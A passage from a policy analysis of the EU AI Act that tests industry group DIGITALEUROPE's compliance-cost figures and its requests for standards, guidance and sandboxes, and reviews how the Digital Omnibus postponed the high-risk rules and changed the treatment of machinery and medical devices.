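By March 2026 the association's estimate had doubled. DIGITALEUROPE's *Omnibus joint industry letter* (2026) put the initial cost for an SME at up to €319,000, or €600,000 with certification and staff, followed by up to €150,000 a year. Unlike the earlier estimate, the letter specified that the SME would be developing a high-risk system. It attributed the €319,000 and €150,000 figures to "the Commission's own analysis", but the 2021 study put annual upkeep at less than half the letter's figure.

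A footnote in the letter also attributes the €319,000 to the Commission's impact assessment, but the figure comes from the supporting study. Mueller had confused the two documents in 2021. Haataja and Bryson, in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, stressed that they must be treated as separate sources because the Commission left some of the study's costs out of its own assessment. A draft cost table printed with the European Commission Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* shows how much the two documents differed. It lists a one-off €6,000 to €7,000 per application for meeting the requirements and €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, but gives only daily and hourly rates for quality management system (QMS) audits.

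The €600,000 figure is based on the German study, *European AI Standards*, for which Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 organisations with between five and 4,000 staff, including the model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing. Kilian is a board member of the German AI Association and runs CertifAI, where Ebel also works. CertifAI tests AI systems and could gain from demand for certification.

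In interviews, AI providers said they expected to spend about €100,000 a year on compliance staff, and one medical technology company expected certification to cost more than €200,000. Legal technology companies reported costs of €200,000 to €300,000 a year. Bonefeld-Dahl listed €300,000, €200,000 and €100,000 in a footnote to her article, which add up to €600,000.

The sum combines estimates from different firms in different sectors, so it does not represent the costs of any company in the study. A legal technology company's yearly total may also already include its compliance staff. The sum treats two yearly costs as an initial cost, to which Bonefeld-Dahl then added up to €150,000 a year.

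Kilian and colleagues summarised the cost as €100,000 to €300,000 a year, which comes to €500,000 to €1.5 million over five years. Their interviews therefore give some reason to think the 2021 estimate was too low. They said such costs might seem reasonable for providers of high-risk systems, but were more concerned about companies whose systems are not high-risk and who seek certification voluntarily.

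DIGITALEUROPE (2026) defended the higher estimate by arguing, fairly, that the 2021 study had missed some real-world costs. CEPS and its partners mostly assumed an industry that had already adjusted to the rules, while companies in 2026 were preparing without harmonised standards. When it proposed the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission conceded that the lack of standards and guidance could significantly increase compliance costs. This is a reason to expect higher costs, but it does not show that €600,000 is the right figure.

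Bonefeld-Dahl also applied these figures to the wrong companies. She gave the example of a 50-person company making an AI tool for sectors such as machinery or medical devices, which she said already had the world's strictest safety rules. Medical device makers must already have a QMS, so the 2021 study's estimate of €159,000 to €202,000 fits them better than €319,000. In May, after negotiators had agreed to exempt machinery from the Act's direct requirements, DIGITALEUROPE said the change would save a typical SME up to €600,000 in duplicated first-year costs. But the German study did not measure how much of the same work machinery law already requires, so it does not show how much of the cost is duplicated.

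The claim about profits has a similar problem. If €400,000 is 40% of a company's profits, as in Mueller's example, its profits are €1 million, and €600,000 would be 60% of them. For €600,000 to be 30% to 40% of profits, as in the industry letter, the company would need profits of €1.5 million to €2 million.

Bonefeld-Dahl's most concrete evidence was an example with no cost figure. She described a manufacturer whose safety barriers were repeatedly set off by animals at night, stopping production. The company developed an AI camera that could tell animals from people, but abandoned the project after assessing the documentation, testing and monitoring that the Act would require. She did not name the company, so nobody can check the account. Still, the 2021 study did not count the loss of useful products like this one.

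### Whether foreign companies escape the burden

DIGITALEUROPE complained in March 2024 that companies outside Europe would escape these burdens, but it overlooked the foreign firms that sell in the EU. McKinsey's *The European Union AI Act* notes that the Act covers tools developed elsewhere even if only their output is used in the EU. A foreign provider of a high-risk system must also appoint a representative in the EU, an expense that European providers do not have.

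Under the 2021 formula, a company pays less per employee if it grows under lighter rules before entering the EU. An American start-up that enters with 100 employees would pay €2,600 to €4,000 per employee in its first year of compliance. A European start-up that has to launch in its home market with ten employees would pay about six times as much per employee. Healthcare companies told Kilian and colleagues that mismatched rules were already delaying their entry into the EU and making the United States more attractive as a first market. European start-ups can also launch in the United States first, but Europe would then lose those early launches, which is what DIGITALEUROPE feared.

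### The investment gap

DIGITALEUROPE (2024) cited the small number of European unicorns, the fourteenfold American lead in private investment, and European start-ups' 6% share of AI venture capital in 2023. In March 2026, Bonefeld-Dahl put the EU's share of global AI investment at 7.5%, and in May DIGITALEUROPE put Europe's at less than 10%, citing Stanford University's AI Index for 2025. These later figures do not show a recovery, because the 6% counted only venture capital. *Measuring AI investment*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, uses a broader measure that includes spending on such things as staff training, software and computer hardware, and estimates that the EU invested €257 billion in AI in 2023.

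The gap is real, but it opened before the Act applied to anyone, and the main requirements for high-risk systems still do not apply in late 2026. Investors may have reacted in advance, as Andrulis said some of his did, but that alone would not explain a fourteenfold difference. DIGITALEUROPE itself suggested a larger cause when it asked the EU to complete its single market in investment. The figures better support a narrower argument, that European start-ups have less capital to absorb any new cost.

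## The requests for standards, guidance and fewer overlapping laws

In March 2024 DIGITALEUROPE mostly wanted help applying a law it could no longer change. By late 2026 the EU had provided part of that help, usually behind schedule, and had postponed the rules on high-risk systems because so much of that help was still missing.

### How harmonised standards work

The AI Act requires a high-risk system to be appropriately accurate, but it does not say how accurate a tool for screening job applicants must be or how its provider should measure this. EU product law leaves such details to harmonised standards, which come about in four steps:

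1. The Commission sends a formal request to the European standards organisations. It sent its first request on AI in 2023 and a revised one in 2025.
2. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two private standards organisations, writes a draft.
3. The national standards bodies that belong to CEN and CENELEC comment on the draft, in a stage called the enquiry.
4. The Commission checks the finished standard against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal.

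In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission said its officials attend the committee as observers without a vote. They can warn that a draft does not match the Act, and the Commission can refuse to cite the resulting standard, but it cannot write the technical content.

Standards are voluntary, but a provider that complies without one has to devise its own tests and persuade an authority that they are good enough. Without standards, some manufacturers would also lose a cheaper way to prove compliance. Toy law, for example, lets a manufacturer assess its own product if it has followed harmonised standards. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, the maker of a toy with a high-risk AI component keeps that option only if it has also applied standards, or equivalent specifications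 from the Commission, that cover all the Act's requirements for such systems. If one standard is missing, the company could have to pay an outside assessor.

### The first standard and the missing ones

DIGITALEUROPE was right to complain that the standards did not exist, and none appeared for more than two years. The first was EN 18286, on quality management systems. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It gives providers a recognised way to meet Article 17 of the Act, which requires such a system, but it does not specify how accurate or secure the product itself must be.

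The standard arrived before 31 January 2027, the publication date forecast in the catalogue entry for its October 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286*. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that the CEN-CENELEC Technical Board, which oversees the standards programme, had taken two decisions to help the committee deliver.

Other standards are further behind. CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) reached the enquiry stage only in May 2026. EN 18286 took eleven and a half months to go from that stage to legal effect. At the same pace, the risk-management standard would take effect in spring 2027, about seven months before the first high-risk rules apply in December 2027. DIGITALEUROPE says companies need at least 12 months after a standard is cited to build it into their products and procedures. EN 18286 gives them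 that long, but the risk-management standard probably will not for listed uses such as recruitment. Providers of AI in regulated products have until August 2028 and should have enough time.

### Whether to reuse global standards

DIGITALEUROPE wanted Europe to reuse global standards, and said 75 of them already supported EU policy on AI. Experts had already agreed on these texts, and a company that sells in several regions would prefer to run one set of procedures. EU law allows such reuse, since a European standard can adopt or adapt an international one.

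The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, objected that existing international standards often address risk in terms of an organisation and its goals. The Act is about risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A bank could manage its own legal and financial exposure well and still use a credit-scoring system that treats some applicants unfairly.

The CEN-CENELEC draft of EN 18286 takes many definitions from international standards and includes tables that match its clauses to ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, and ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management. But it changes the meaning of "quality" from one that includes what customers expect, as in ISO 9001, to compliance with the Act, including the protection of fundamental rights. A company certified under ISO/IEC 42001 can reuse much of its work, but the certification does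 not give it a presumption of compliance with the Act.

This supports DIGITALEUROPE's view that Europe need not start from scratch, but it does not show that reuse would have been much faster. In February 2026, the association said that some of the supporting international standards were not due until April to September of that year.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) argued that industry dominates the forums that write the standards, that these forums meet behind closed doors, and that independent experts and civil society have little say. Writing a standard on bias means deciding which differences in treatment are acceptable, which is a political choice as well as a technical one.

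The NGO took its complaint to the Ombudsman. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, and it wanted consultants to name their clients. The Commission replied that CEN and CENELEC must report every six months on how they involve small firms and societal groups. But the Commission had already told the NGO that it had no documents showing who the experts worked for, which makes its oversight of the balance among them hard to trust. In November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

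Consumer groups have some access to standard-setting. ANEC, which represents consumers in that process, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). But taking part does not guarantee influence, and a small organisation cannot send experts to as many meetings as a large company can.

DIGITALEUROPE also asked for international alignment on matters such as the definition of AI. The EU had already largely aligned its definition, because the Act's wording closely follows that of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. A shared definition helps an exporter little if each country attaches different duties to it. The tables that link EN 18286 to international standards are probably more useful in practice.

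### The portal, the guidelines and the sandboxes

Of DIGITALEUROPE's requests, the EU came closest to granting the one for an online portal, which it set up almost exactly as proposed. The Commission runs a single information platform for the Act. Companies can answer questions about their AI system in its compliance checker to see which rules are likely to apply, and can send further questions to the AI Act Service Desk.

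A checker works well for clear cases, such as software for sorting CVs, which is high-risk. Harder cases depend on how authorities read the law, and the checker's answer does not bind them. For example, a company whose tool only highlights spelling mistakes in job applications needs to know whether the tool influences hiring decisions enough to count as high-risk.

The Commission's guidelines on high-risk classification are supposed to answer such questions, but the Commission missed the Act's deadline of 2 February 2026 for issuing them. By June it had released a draft that covers the classification thresholds, the role of human oversight and complex or interconnected systems, according to *EU AI Act* (2026), an article by the Irish law firm Arthur Cox. The Commission also has until 1 August 2027 to explain how companies should apply the Act together with product-safety laws, and until 2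 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring products after sale.

The Digital Omnibus also clarified one of the AI Act's classification rules. An AI component that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar purposes no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. This should exempt some manufacturers from the high-risk rules.

Sandboxes have made less progress. They are valuable to a small firm because the authorities cannot fine it under the Act for mistakes made in the sandbox if it follows the agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith. But close supervision takes staff, so a sandbox can handle only a limited number of projects. DIGITALEUROPE wanted enough capacity for every company that asks. The Act requires only that each member state have at least one sandbox, which it may share with others, and sets no minimum size.

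The deadline for opening the sandboxes was 2 August 2026, and the omnibus postponed it by a year. The last sandboxes could therefore open only four months before the rules for listed uses start. The original timetable set both for the same day, but four months is still a short time to test a product and then change it.

The omnibus also lets the AI Office open a sandbox at EU level, with priority for smaller firms. This sandbox covers only systems the office supervises, mainly those whose developer also made the underlying model and those built into very large online platforms. A start-up that builds a recruitment tool on another company's model would normally have to use a national sandbox.

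The request for answers within three months was partly redundant, because the Act already gave authorities three months to decide on an application to join a sandbox. It set no such limit for ordinary compliance questions, where companies would benefit most from one.

### Healthcare as a test of overlapping laws

DIGITALEUROPE's two healthcare examples would come under the Act in different ways. As the association described it, OnCompass's software informs a cancer diagnosis, which makes it a medical device. The EU's Medical Device Regulation generally requires an outside body to assess such software. Being a medical device that needs this assessment makes it high-risk under the AI Act.

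Whether Corti's product is high-risk under the Act depends on what it does. The Act lists evaluating and classifying emergency calls, and triaging emergency patients, as high-risk uses. Software that listens to a call and helps to decide how urgent it is would qualify even if it were not a medical device, but software that only writes up the conversation afterwards probably would not. If the emergency product is also a medical device that needs an outside assessment, the omnibus directs the company to follow the procedure in medical-device law instead of undergoing a separate assessment under the Act.

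Neither company would necessarily have to change what it already sells. A system on the market before the high-risk rules start need not comply with them until its design changes significantly. This helps less with software that its maker often retrains. Systems intended for public authorities, probably including software for a public ambulance service, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The two laws ask for many of the same things:

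| Subject | Medical-device law | What the AI Act adds |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Risks to patients and users | Risks to fundamental rights |
| Evidence | Clinical evaluation of the device | Checks on training and test data, including for bias |
| Quality management | A full system | Procedures for data and AI, which can go into the existing system |
| Technical file | Design, testing and performance | Details of the model and its data, in the same file |
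| Use by staff | Safe design and instructions | A design that lets people understand and override the output |
| After sale | Monitoring and reports of serious incidents | Monitoring of the AI, and reports of breaches of fundamental rights |

Much of the overlap is therefore in the procedures. The Act allows companies to combine them, and the draft of EN 18286 states that a provider does not need a second quality management system, giving medical-device makers as an example. Combining two systems still takes work, and a company must be able to show which part of its file meets which law.

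DIGITALEUROPE says the bodies that assess devices are a more serious problem, because they are already short of capacity and are not necessarily equipped or willing to qualify under the AI Act as well. Its best evidence was the Commission's December 2025 proposal to move medical devices from Section A of the Act's Annex I to Section B. The Act applies directly to AI in Section A products, while for Section B products, lawmakers write AI requirements into the sector's own law. DIGITALEUROPE took the proposal as an admission that applying the Act directly to heavily regulated products does not work.

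The case for keeping medical devices in Section A is that AI fails in ways older device rules did not anticipate. The omnibus lists bias, unpredictable behaviour, weak robustness, attacks by outsiders and a lack of transparency, and says that the Act's requirements complement product law without duplicating it. A cancer detector could do well on average and still miss tumours in the kinds of patients who were rare in its training data. A good clinical evaluation might reveal this, but the Act requires the provider to check the data for such gaps beforehand. Moving devices to Section B would leave that safeguard to a later change in medical law, so it might arrive late or in a weaker form.

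Legislators kept medical devices in Section A but tried to reduce the duplication. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must identify where product law already protects people at least as well as the Act, so that companies can skip the duplicated requirements. Bodies that assess medical devices can temporarily check AI under their existing status if they meet certain conditions. They must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028, six months before the rules for devices take effect, so a shortage of assessors remains possible. The compromise seems reasonable, but its value to companies like OnCompass depends on how much duplication the Commission removes.

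### The Digital Omnibus on AI

In the preamble to its omnibus law, the European Union accepted companies' main argument about readiness. It said that late standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment procedures had made the compliance burden "heavier than expected". The law postponed the high-risk rules for listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

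DIGITALEUROPE wanted the delay but opposed combining it with deeper reform in one law. In *AI Act delay is not enough* (February 2026), it urged legislators to pass the delay quickly on its own, then take their time over the reform. Otherwise, it argued, any serious amendment would seem to endanger the delay, so legislators would pass a "lightly amended text" and leave its flaws in place for years. It pointed out that the AI Act had taken 39 months from proposal to publication, while legislators had only a few months for the omnibus.

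It also wanted the two new dates to be fixed. The Commission had proposed letting the rules start earlier, once standards and guidance were available. That would have tied the deadline to the tools companies need, but without a fixed date companies could not have planned for it.

Legislators kept the package together and set fixed dates. They also moved machinery to Section B, a structural change that counts against DIGITALEUROPE's prediction that haste would rule out serious reform. The omission of medical devices, however, is consistent with that prediction.

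In May, after negotiators agreed on the text, DIGITALEUROPE called the machinery change a major win and the treatment of medical devices a missed opportunity. It said that 95% of Europe's medical technology companies were SMEs and innovative scale-ups, and that companies no longer launched new devices first in the EU. Bonefeld-Dahl's verdict was "Draghi 1, Red Tape 0", a reference to Mario Draghi, whose 2024 report on European competitiveness had criticised the EU's regulatory burden.

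The association overstated the gain for machinery. It said manufacturers would no longer face a "double conformity assessment", but the Act had already made its requirements part of the assessment under product law. Manufacturers did have to work with two laws and two sets of standards, which the change will simplify. However, the Commission must add rules matching the Act's requirements to the machinery law, covering product design, quality management and monitoring after sale, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. A manufacturer of an AI camera that stops a machine when a person comes near, for example, will still have to test and document the camera.

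DIGITALEUROPE said the move to Section B reflected a key proposal in a letter it had led, which more than 50 associations signed. The letter shows that it campaigned for the change, but doesn't establish that the campaign caused it. The reasons given in the omnibus are the possible overlap with machinery law and the particular nature of the sector. Several of the association's other requests failed, at least in part. It had wanted every product law in Section A to move. It had also asked for the full explanation of the exemption for existing systems to go into the binding articles, but legislators left part of it in the preamble.

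The request to sort out overlapping laws went well beyond product safety, but the omnibus did little about the other overlaps. It lets companies refer to their data protection assessment when they assess a system's effect on fundamental rights. It also repeats an existing rule that products meeting the EU's cybersecurity law for connected products can count as meeting the Act's cybersecurity requirements. In February, DIGITALEUROPE had complained that the heaviest burdens on industry, under that cybersecurity law and the Data Act, remained untouched.

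### Objections to the delay

Civil-society groups such as the network European Digital Rights opposed the omnibus as a retreat from protections the EU had promised. Greens and Left MEPs made similar objections. If a recruitment system wrongly rejects an applicant in early 2027, the applicant can still rely on data protection and discrimination law. But the provider will not yet have to meet the Act's requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight, which would make the error less likely and easier to prove.

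Supporters of the delay can answer that rules without standards or working authorities protect people poorly. Companies that tried to comply would have spent heavily on guesses about what the law requires, with little risk of inspection for those that didn't try. This is a good argument for some delay, but a weaker argument that delay was the only choice, because the Act lets the Commission write common specifications when standards are late, and these give companies the same presumption of compliance as standards do. The omnibus gives the lack of such specifications as one reason for postponing the rules.

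The delay will also have effects after 2027, because systems already on the market are exempt until their design changes significantly. Companies now have 16 more months to launch listed high-risk systems under the old rules. According to the preamble, a company that sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling the same model afterwards. A private employer could therefore buy a recruitment system in 2029 that has never met the Act's main requirements, if the provider has left the design largely unchanged.
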